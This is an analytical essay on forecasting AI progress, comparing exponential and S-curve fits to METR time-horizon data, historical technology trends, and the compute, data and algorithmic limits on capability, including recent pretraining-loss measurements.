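In December 2025, before the paper came out, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, though with a very wide interval. About two weeks after the paper, METR added Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Part of the jump came from the revised task set, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the paper's implied ceiling by 55% as well brings it to about five hours, just below Opus 4.6's interval. According to Faisal, the best models had reached about a working week by November 2026, roughly eight times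 the raised ceiling. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave the forecast first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame".

The two-component curve held up longer because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart in May, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and didn't update the chart again until November, so for months there was nothing to check the curve against. The November update showed no break in the trend. The best models reached about twice the level of the long-run exponential, which Cotra had calculated would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The two-component curve, which flattened from July onwards, underestimated them by even more.

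Overreacting in the other direction is just as easy. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6 she raised her guess to over 100 hours, though she warned that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. At the current pace, a time horizon of one working week in November would grow to about 50 hours by the end of December. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but her January range looks better than the revision.

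The failure of one S-curve rules out a ceiling of a few hours, but growth could still have a higher ceiling. A ceiling of a working year would have produced almost the same points so far as no ceiling at all.

### Four trends that fit equally well

The LessWrong reanalysis compared several trends on equal terms. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for models and benchmarks. The AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Each task's difficulty is the sum of a part that rises with the logarithm of the time people take to do it and a random part, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

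The model was then fitted with four different trends in ability over time. In the linear trend, ability rises by a constant amount per month, which means exponential growth in hours. The quadratic trend accelerates, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities of success were almost equally accurate.

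Their forecasts were very different. These are the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals:

| Trend in ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
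| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The post mentions 125 years as a possible threshold for the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The linear and quadratic trends give dates ten months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the further one. The intervals are also too narrow, as the author says, because the calculation treats the human times as exact.

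A commenter from METR's side objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the trends would fit the earlier AI models badly. The author refitted all four trends to the full record, which brought their scores closer together, to within about three points. The longer record has a kink in 2024 that no smooth trend fits well, so adding the earlier models did little to separate the forecasts.

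Within the power-law family, the data gave no support to growth slower than exponential. But for a trend that goes to infinity on a particular date, the data hardly changed the estimate of that date from the one implied by the author's prior assumptions.

Commenters also disagreed about how long the horizons are. The reanalysis put the 80% horizon of one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, at about five minutes for a randomly chosen task and 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. METR's figure was 42 minutes. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. One likely reason for the difference is that the reanalysis mixed guessed and measured human times, so bad guesses made the tasks look more varied than they are. Using the random task instead of the average one delays the forecast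 date for a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 months on the quadratic trend and 20 months on the linear one.

The equal scores are also limited evidence, because leaving out single results and predicting them from the rest tests how well a curve fills gaps in the past. Nguyen and Fithian used a similar method, fitting their flexible curves to four-fifths of the data and scoring them on the remaining fifth, and showed that the curves estimate horizons better than METR's method does. They did not use release dates in the fit, and they do not dispute the exponential growth. To test a trend, a forecaster has to leave out the latest models and predict their results from those of earlier ones.

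The November figures are a first test of this kind. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 40 hours reaches a working month of 167 hours in mid-2027, earlier than all the average dates in the table. It reaches a calendar month of 720 hours in early 2028, close to the power law's date. Either way, the figures slightly favor the faster trends over the linear one. They don't rule out the saturating trend, because a week is well short of a month.

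### A ceiling on ability and a ceiling on hours

Ge and colleagues fit a single S-curve to the time horizon itself, whereas the saturating trend in the reanalysis is an S-curve in ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. The claim that AI has passed its inflection point therefore means something different in each case.

Suppose ability follows a logistic curve s(t) from 0 to 1, and the horizon rises with it from a floor h₁ to a ceiling h₂. Then

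h(t) = h₁ · (h₂/h₁)^s(t)

At the inflection point of ability, s is one half, so the horizon is √(h₁h₂), the geometric mean of the floor and the ceiling. If the floor is one minute and the ceiling is 10,000 minutes, about a working month, the inflection comes at 100 minutes and the horizon will still grow a hundredfold. If the horizon itself follows an S-curve with the same ceiling, the inflection comes at 5,000 minutes and only one doubling remains.

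On METR's logarithmic chart, a ceiling on hours would leave the line straight until the last few doublings and then bend it, whereas a ceiling on ability would make the line steepen at first, run straightest around the middle and then gradually flatten. The fall in doubling time from seven months to about four therefore doesn't rule out a plateau, because it is compatible with an S-curve in ability that is still in its lower half.

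A ceiling on ability would give more warning of a plateau than a ceiling on hours. When the horizon in this example reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the doubling time is a third longer than at its shortest, compared with a ninth longer under a ceiling on hours. But the height of the plateau is harder to estimate with a ceiling on ability, because a 10% error in the range of ability changes the ceiling in hours by a factor of 2.5.

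### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemics are the usual example of an exponential that turns into an S-curve. Epidemiologists know far more about the mechanism behind their curves than AI forecasters do about theirs, but they still can't tell from early case numbers when the turning point will come.

Two hypothetical diseases spread through a population where nobody is immune. Patients with the first are infectious for ten days and infect three other people on average. Patients with the second are infectious for two and a half days and infect one and a half people on average. Early on, both curves are identical because infections grow at 20% a day, since (3 − 1)/10 and (1.5 − 1)/2.5 are both 0.2, and double every three and a half days. In the standard model, the number of infectious people peaks when each patient infects one other on average. That happens once two thirds of the population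 have caught the first disease, or one third have caught the second.

Doctors can tell the diseases apart by observing how long patients stay infectious, which the curve doesn't show. Alexander similarly writes that one can forecast an epidemic by knowing how quickly it spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people are susceptible. Even then, growth may stop earlier than calculated because frightened people stay at home and governments close schools.

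AI progress has no agreed counterpart to the susceptible population in an epidemic. Computing power, data and money are candidates, and forecasters can measure them separately from the capability trend. An estimate of the ceiling based on them is more likely to be accurate than one based on the bend in the curve.

### A checklist for published fits

Most published fits of AI progress come with a chart, a date and a measure of error. A reader can check them without redoing the statistics:

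1. Find out which quantity has the ceiling. Past the inflection of an S-curve in hours, one doubling remains at most. Past the inflection of one in ability, there may be many.
2. Look at what the fit minimised. Errors in raw hours favour the newest models, while errors in logarithms treat all models alike. Rival curves need the same criterion.
3. Compare the gap between the rival curves at the last data point with the uncertainty of that point. If the gap is smaller, the choice of curve came from somewhere other than the data.
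4. Ask for the fit without the two latest models. If the inflection moves by a year or more, ignore its date.
5. Look for a range of ceilings. If the upper end is infinite, the fit has not found a ceiling.
6. Check whether the longest tasks have measured human times, and whether the task set changed along the way. Either can create a bend or hide one.
7. Give little credit for a good fit to old points and much more for correct predictions of models released after the forecast.
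8. Note when the rival forecasts first differ by more than the measurement error. Before that date, a forecast that still looks right has not passed a test.
9. Ask what would cause the slowdown, and whether anyone has measured that cause separately.

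## Check how earlier trends ended

A fit to AI data can't show when growth will end, but many older trends have already ended or have continued past their predicted end. Forecasters can learn from them what usually stops a trend and how far ahead people have managed to predict it.

### Plateaus called too early

The International Energy Agency's projections of solar power are the best-known case. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart of the projections from successive editions of the agency's yearly outlook. The agency repeatedly projected that new installations would level off or even dip, but they kept growing at about the same rate.

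Official scenarios for solar power were already far below the trend when Farmer and Lafond (2015) wrote *How predictable is technological progress?*. In an agency scenario with a high share of renewables, solar panels generated 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, while a simple extension of the trend gave solar a fifth of all energy consumption by 2027. The extension was much too fast, since solar still supplies far less than a fifth of the world's energy. But growth hasn't levelled off either. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) forecasts that solar output in 2050 will roughly equal all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90% interval from a sixth of that amount to six times as much.

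The United Nations made a similar mistake in projecting birth rates. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, it repeatedly expected the fall to slow from about the time of each projection. Birth rates can't fall below zero, so the UN was right that the decline must end. Alexander notes that it may have ended in South Korea last year but continues in Colombia and Chile.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) recount in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970 and didn't exceed that level until almost half a century later, with the new technique of fracking. World production kept rising past Hubbert's dates and past a long series of later predictions. Hubbert's world forecast failed even though he had an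 estimate of how much oil was in the ground, which is more information than most curve-fitters have.

These errors have a statistical cause. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates. Until the epidemic reached its real inflection point, each fit placed that point close to the date of the forecast. A forecaster who refits such a curve every year can therefore predict every year that growth is about to slow.

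Wagenvoort measured the bias towards a low ceiling by simulating 10,000 logistic curves with a known ceiling and fitting them at different stages. When the curves had reached 5% of their ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value, and the fits put the inflection about seven years ahead instead of ten. The bias lasted until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible, but estimates of the growth rate were about right throughout. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, adds that noisier data make this bias worse.

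Multiplying every early estimate by 2.5 to correct for this would be rash. With a different, very common fitting method, the middle half of Wagenvoort's estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it.

Logistic fits become reliable only late in a trend. Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to work out the uncertainties. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports that the error in the ceiling is below 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. METR's measurements of the best models are far less accurate than that, and data covering half the curve would have to reach the inflection point. The result is also a best case, because the simulated data came from true logistic curves.

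*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) proves a related limit for standard models of epidemics and product sales. In common cases, no unbiased estimate based on the curve alone can be reliable until more than two thirds of the time to the peak has passed. Forecasters can get around this limit with outside information, such as data from regions an epidemic reached earlier.

### Trends that stopped

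Extrapolation has failed just as badly. In November 1945 a British jet set an airspeed record of about 975 km/h. By 1976 the record was about 3,500 km/h, so it had doubled roughly every 17 years. Another fifty years at that pace would have brought it to about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, but the 1976 record still stands.

Alexander attributes the rise in speed to three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody was willing to pay for another. Higher speeds were physically possible, since the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, had flown twice as fast in 1967. But extra speed was worth less and less, because each doubling saves half as much time as the one before. A flight of 6,000 km takes 6 hours 40 minutes at 900 km/h. The first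 doubling saves 3 hours 20 minutes, the second saves 1 hour 40 minutes, and the third saves 50 minutes. Fuel use, heating and noise also get worse as speed increases.

Processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, hit a physical obstacle. They doubled about every two years in the 1990s and reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Twenty more years at that rate would have produced chips running at almost 4,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors reach only about 6. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

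C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance being switched, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. As transistors shrank, engineers could lower the voltage, which offset the extra heat from a higher frequency. Eventually they could hardly lower it any further, because the tiny transistors would have leaked too much current. Faster clocks then simply made chips hotter.

But transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper, and chipmakers used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. An exponential forecast made in 2004 would have worked well for total computing power but would have been wrong by a factor of several hundred for clock speed. Extra cores were not a perfect substitute for higher clock speeds, because if a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

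### How one S-curve follows another

A trend can stay exponential even though each technique behind it eventually stops improving. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the standard example. To print smaller features, chipmakers moved from mercury lamps to ultraviolet lasers and then to extreme ultraviolet light. Each light source could print only so fine a pattern, but the next one was ready in time. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year for almost four decades.

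If each technique improves the measure by a factor G before it gives out, and a new one takes over every L years, the long-run growth rate is

ln G / L

The trend depends on how often new techniques arrive as well as on how good they are. If each technique in the worked example multiplies capability by ten, a new one has to arrive about every 13 months for capability to keep doubling every four months. Getting from 1 to 100 takes two of these steps. If each step takes a year longer than planned, the large effect comes after a little over four years instead of a little over two. That delay matters for planning, but it is not a permanent limit on capability.

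A new technology can overtake an old one more than once before it stays ahead. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes how liquid-crystal displays first passed cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and passed them permanently in 2001. Sony kept investing in tubes and later had to form a joint venture with Samsung, which had backed liquid crystals. A forecast that tubes were near their limit would have been correct, but it would have been a poor forecast for screens in general because liquid-crystal displays overtook tubes.

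AI can follow the pattern of Moore's law only if researchers keep finding new techniques fast enough and somebody pays for them, even if each costs more than the last. According to Ge and colleagues, reasoning training replaced scale as the main source of growth in 2024, and growth has continued since. But one or two such transitions are a short record compared with the chip industry's.

AI would follow the pattern of airspeed if another doubling of capability cost more than it was worth to customers and governments. This could happen far below any physical limit. The warning sign would be developers cancelling a new generation of models that their engineers knew how to build. This outcome seems less likely for AI than for aircraft as long as better models can do work that earlier ones could not do at all, because each improvement then opens a new market rather than just saving a few minutes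 in an existing one, as faster aircraft did.

AI could also follow the clock-speed pattern, with single models no longer improving while developers keep running more of them in parallel. How much that would matter depends on how well large projects can be divided, and Cotra doubts they can be divided fully.

### How well exponentials predict

Individual cases can support either side, so studies that applied the same test to many technologies are better evidence. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). The data for each technology covered 10 to 39 years. For each year, they fitted six formulas to only the earlier data, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

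The best forecasts came from Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was almost as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison.

The two laws did almost equally well because production itself usually grew exponentially. If cost c depends on cumulative production x, and x grows at a rate g, then

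c = Bx^(−w) and x = x₀e^(gt), so c = Bx₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with a rate of wg. The laws disagree only when production stops growing exponentially, and the data contain few such cases. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that Wright's law has only a slight advantage and that the two laws usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. For AI the difference could be important. If progress depends on accumulated effort, as in Wright's law, it will slow down when spending on chips and research stops growing exponentially, even if no technique has reached its limit.

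Farmer and Lafond asked how large the errors of an exponential forecast should be. They treated progress as a random walk with a trend, so that a good or bad year shifts the whole future path. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of change and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in logarithms, is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With m = 5, the sum is 10 at five years, 30 at ten years and 100 at twenty. Typical errors are therefore about three times as large at twenty years as at five.

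They tested this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using six years of data to predict up to 20 years ahead. After they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, the errors grew as predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts were not significantly too high or too low. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

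The uncertainty is still large. Although the price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year for three decades, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. An error of a given size represents less time when growth is fast. A forecast error of a factor of 2.7 amounts to ten years of progress for solar panels but less than six months for a capability that doubles every four months.

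Neither of these studies compared the exponential with an S-curve. Sood and colleagues did, and the exponential did poorly. They recorded the performance of the best product on sale for 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries, and held back the last five years of each record to test the forecasts. The median error in the natural logarithm of performance was 0.45 for the exponential, 0.27 for the logistic curve and 0.24 for a forecast of no change. Their own model, in which performance jumps and then stays flat for a time, had an error of 0.20. The exponential was therefore typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, and the no-change forecast by about 1.3.

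In a second comparison, which also used information such as the number of competing technologies, the logistic curve gave the best forecast for 5 of the 25 technologies and the exponential for 1. The step model was best, or tied for best, for 10. So most individual technologies in the sample followed neither smooth curve closely.

Part of the disagreement with the cost studies comes from what each study measured. The best incandescent lamp on sale went an average of almost 20 years between improvements in performance, so a flat-line forecast is hard to beat over five years. The five test years, 2005 to 2009, also included a financial crisis. More importantly, Sood and colleagues followed single techniques, such as the cathode-ray tube, whereas many cost records follow a product, such as the transistor, whose makers were free to change techniques. If successive S-curves keep trends going,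 the exponential should do better on the second kind of record. METR's time horizon is the second kind, since it follows the best model of any design.

### The base rate after selection

Moore's law is famous because it lasted. Exponential trends that stop after a few years rarely become famous, so a list of famous exponentials is poor evidence of how long an ordinary one will last. Alexander's list of plateaus that people predicted too early is also selective, because it leaves out the ones they predicted correctly. Wagenvoort compiled 120 historical adoption records but kept only those that covered a complete S-curve, so every trend in the collection had ended.

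Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement. As a rough base rate, then, about four in five technologies improved, even in a collection limited to those for which someone had kept records. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which generally became two or three times more expensive, and whose cost experts had underestimated by about a factor of three for decades. Dropping the 13 also makes Farmer and Lafond's forecasts look more accurate, because they judged each technology on its full record, including the years they would later forecast. A technology that improved for six years and then stalled could therefore be excluded from the test. Nagy and colleagues did not filter their data in this way and also found costs forecastable, which suggests that this bias does not fully explain the accuracy of Farmer and Lafond's forecasts.

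Based on earlier trends, the best single guess for a technology that has improved exponentially for several years is that it will continue to improve at about the same rate for the next few, with a wide margin of error.

That favours the exponential in the worked example, where the large effect is only 27 months away. But those 27 months contain 6.6 doublings, about a hundredfold improvement, and most technologies in these studies improved far too slowly to test whether a trend lasts for that many doublings. At 7% a year, a fairly typical rate in Farmer and Lafond's data, twenty years of progress is only about two doublings. Judging by the rates and record lengths they list, just four of the 53 technologies clearly improved more than a hundredfold: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and DNA sequencing. Even DNA sequencing, the fastest, took about ten months to halve in cost.

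If trends end mainly because institutions and markets change, their length is best measured in years, and the base rate supports continued growth in AI over the next two years. If they end because techniques reach their limits or each step takes more resources than the last, doublings are the better unit, and only a few exceptional cases remain as evidence. The histories of airspeed and clock speeds both support using doublings. If we count that way, the most relevant precedent may be AI's own record, since METR's time horizon has grown from a few seconds to a working week since 2019, or about 15 doublings.

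## Estimate where the ceiling lies

Neither curve fits nor earlier trends show how far AI capability will rise, so a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from the causes of the growth. Developers build better models by using more computing power (compute) and by getting more out of each unit of it through better data and algorithms. Call the compute C and the efficiency S. Their product is known as effective compute, and in a simple model capability rises as a power of it:

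A/A₀ = (CS / C₀S₀)^a

Suppose that in the worked example compute and efficiency each quadruple every year, and that a is 0.75. Each then multiplies capability by about 2.8 a year, and together they produce the example's eightfold yearly growth. If compute stops growing while efficiency keeps improving, capability still doubles every eight months. If compute stops growing a year from now, capability reaches 100 after 41 months instead of 27.

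A slower exponential has no ceiling. Growth levels off only if all the inputs stop growing or if further increases in them bring smaller and smaller gains.

### Computing power, money and energy

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Much of that growth came from running more chips for longer, which takes money and electricity.

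Suppose a developer's largest data centre costs $50 billion and draws one gigawatt, and both figures triple every year. In less than six years the site would need more than the roughly 500 gigawatts that all American power stations produce on average. In about seven years it would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year. Growth would slow well before then, because investors would want matching revenue and turbines, transformers and power lines take years to build. More efficient chips help, but efficiency improves by much less than threefold a year.

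A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the recent growth in training compute to last until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt sites for a single AI company would be finished. By rough estimates, two-gigawatt sites could give the models of 2028 to 2030 about 900 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or about threefold growth a year since GPT-4's release in 2023. Another such increase might require a company with a trillion dollars in yearly revenue and might not come until the mid-2030s. On these estimates, compute can keep growing quickly for another two to four years.

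Leading developers still have room to train models with more compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so these models used less than five times as much compute more than three years later.

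A limit on the size of single training runs would therefore slow progress less than the compute trend suggests. But according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A compute shortage could slow capability gains mainly because researchers would run fewer experiments and so find fewer new algorithms.

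### Data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The supply of human-written text grows far more slowly than developers' compute, so developers have had to collect more of the existing text and filter it better.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better training recipes. They took a public training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score twelvefold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they increased compute efficiency about 44-fold, or 88% a year.

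Data accounts for about two thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same share held in the worked example and data stopped improving, the doubling time would rise from four months to six. Patel and Han explain that this could happen because nobody is producing another internet and filtering a fixed collection can improve it only so far, but they have no evidence that it is happening. Whether it does depends largely on how well synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, can replace human text.

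The share is probably lower for leading models. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and Patel and Han suspect that large models need less careful filtering because they have spare capacity.

The supply of data for reinforcement learning depends on how many tasks developers can build and reliably score automatically. Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, according to 凤凰网. This makes a general data wall less likely, but it helps much less with skills that are hard to score.

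### Algorithms

Algorithmic progress is the hardest input to put a limit on, because nobody knows how efficient the best possible algorithm would be. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

Some of this progress depends on growing compute, because certain algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company trains a model with the new algorithms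 and only 10²⁵ operations, the old algorithms can match it with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so without extra compute the new algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient.

In the worked example, a correction of that size would make the doubling time after compute stops growing about ten and a half months instead of eight. Davidson expects the effect to be small because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for extra compute to inflate the result.

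New methods can also give a temporary boost. Developers can expand reinforcement learning much faster than total training compute while it takes up a small share of that total, but once its share is large, it can grow only as fast as everything else. The comment under *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written around the time of GPT-5, suggested that this catching-up explained the then-recent acceleration in METR's trend and would permanently bring the trend forward by less than a year. METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months gives no sign that the boost has ended, although another source of growth may have replaced it.

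Companies can slow down deliberately as well. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. In the worked example, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time. AI's help with research speeds up progress and could outweigh delays of this size.

### Ceilings at different heights

Ord notes that the upper limit on AI capability could be conceptual or practical. The possible ceilings run from the limits of intelligence itself to stalls that have little to do with any limit:

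| Ceiling | What sets it | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Problems that more thinking can't solve | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The least energy and computation a task needs | More resources |
| Hardware paradigm | How far engineers can improve silicon chips | Another kind of computer |
| Algorithmic paradigm | What current training methods can teach | Another way of learning |
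| Training data | The stock of useful text and scorable tasks | Synthetic data, or methods that need less data |
| Earlier stalls | Failed projects, lack of money, legal limits | Time, investment or a change of policy |

The limit on how much intelligence can improve performance differs from task to task. In noughts and crosses, a child can reach it by learning to play perfectly. In weather forecasting, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast, so even a perfect reasoner could predict the weather only so far ahead. Drug design and mathematics have no known limit close to the human level.

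The other ceilings can lie orders of magnitude apart because most of them apply to only one method. Current AI chips use roughly 10⁻¹² joules per arithmetic operation. The physical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, some 300 million times less. One operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but it probably still allows a thousandfold improvement or more. Silicon chips may stop improving long before they reach the physical minimum. A shortage of text could slow progress within a year or two, while the physical limits are still far off.

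Anyone who argues that AI will hit a limit should name the limit and estimate how long it would take to get around it. A data shortage would only pause progress if researchers solved it in a year, but it would be the real ceiling if they never did, however far away the physical limits are.

### What the human brain shows

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), a former researcher at Epoch AI, compares two ways to forecast AI: extrapolating from what it can do now, and reasoning from first principles about how hard each task is. He considers extrapolation more reliable for tasks that AI already does with basic competence. For tasks that it can hardly do at all, there is no trend to extend, so he would start from the resources that a human brain needs.

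His examples show how misleading present abilities can be. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in twenty years. Their answers, when extrapolated, put human-level AI a century or more away. In a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, the AI researcher Andrew Ng left out programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

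Erdil estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Someone aged 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Leading AI models passed that amount around 2023. Developers can also match the brain's running speed and, for most tasks, the amount of data that a person learns from. On this account, they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found the brain's algorithm through a search that Erdil estimates took at most 10⁴⁵ operations.

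Erdil turns this into a rough probability. AI developers had used a total of between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations by early 2025. He assumes that the amount needed to find a good enough algorithm is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between that total and 10⁴⁵. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of about 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but says the true probability should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

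The 20% estimate depends heavily on the upper bound. If the search starts from 10²⁸ operations and needs at most 10³⁶, the same calculation gives 38%. This makes the probability weak evidence about the date.

The brain itself is much better evidence about the ceiling. It shows that physics allows human-level performance on every task people can do, using about 20 watts. An argument that AI must level off below human level has to rely on the lower ceilings, such as those set by algorithms or data. But the brain isn't evidence of how far above human level the ceiling lies, or how soon AI will reach it.

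### The pretraining wall

Pretraining is the best case for testing claims about a ceiling, because people announced that it had reached a ceiling, and two companies later published the data. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet. Some researchers disagreed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, recalls saying throughout 2025 that pretraining was merely "boring", while reinforcement learning got the attention.

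Outsiders couldn't settle the matter until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. A base model has been pretrained but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, for a very large body of data, and argues that progress in pretraining is central to understanding AI.

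The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. The model reads a text it has not seen in training and assigns a probability p to each token, a word or piece of a word, before seeing it. If the text is "I really like chocolate", the last p is the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after reading the first three words. For N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

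OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. The typical probability of the correct token is e^(−L), where L is the loss, so it rose from 37% to 47% and then 48%. Used as a compressor, GPT-6.2 Astra could store the same code in 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5.

Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that METR fitted two straight lines to the data. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of about four to ten.

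*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The sceptics had therefore described the company's models of that period fairly well, but they were wrong to treat the flat stretch as a ceiling.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

More compute alone would normally produce the opposite pattern. In the usual scaling law, loss falls towards a floor E as compute grows:

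L = E + αC^(−β)

The floor exists because some text, such as a random password, is unpredictable even in principle. If compute grows at a constant percentage rate, the distance to the floor shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so the curve gets flatter. A steeper fall requires a burst of extra compute, better algorithms or better data.

Faster progress in algorithms is one explanation, and it fits Kaplan's view of where recent gains have come from. If this explanation is right, the new pace could last.

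Another possible explanation is a backlog of improvements. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would then have applied all those improvements together and used the extra compute that had become available since. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat.

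The average rates fit a backlog well. The loss fell by a little under 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-4o in May 2024, and at almost exactly the same rate from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. But this match may depend on the choice of these three models, since GPT-4 was already close to GPT-4o's level in early 2023.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts for November 2027. The loss would fall from GPT-6.2 Astra's level to about 0.70 if progress returned to its long-run average pace, or to about 0.61 if the recent pace continued. OpenAI's unreleased model has already achieved half the reduction needed to reach 0.70.

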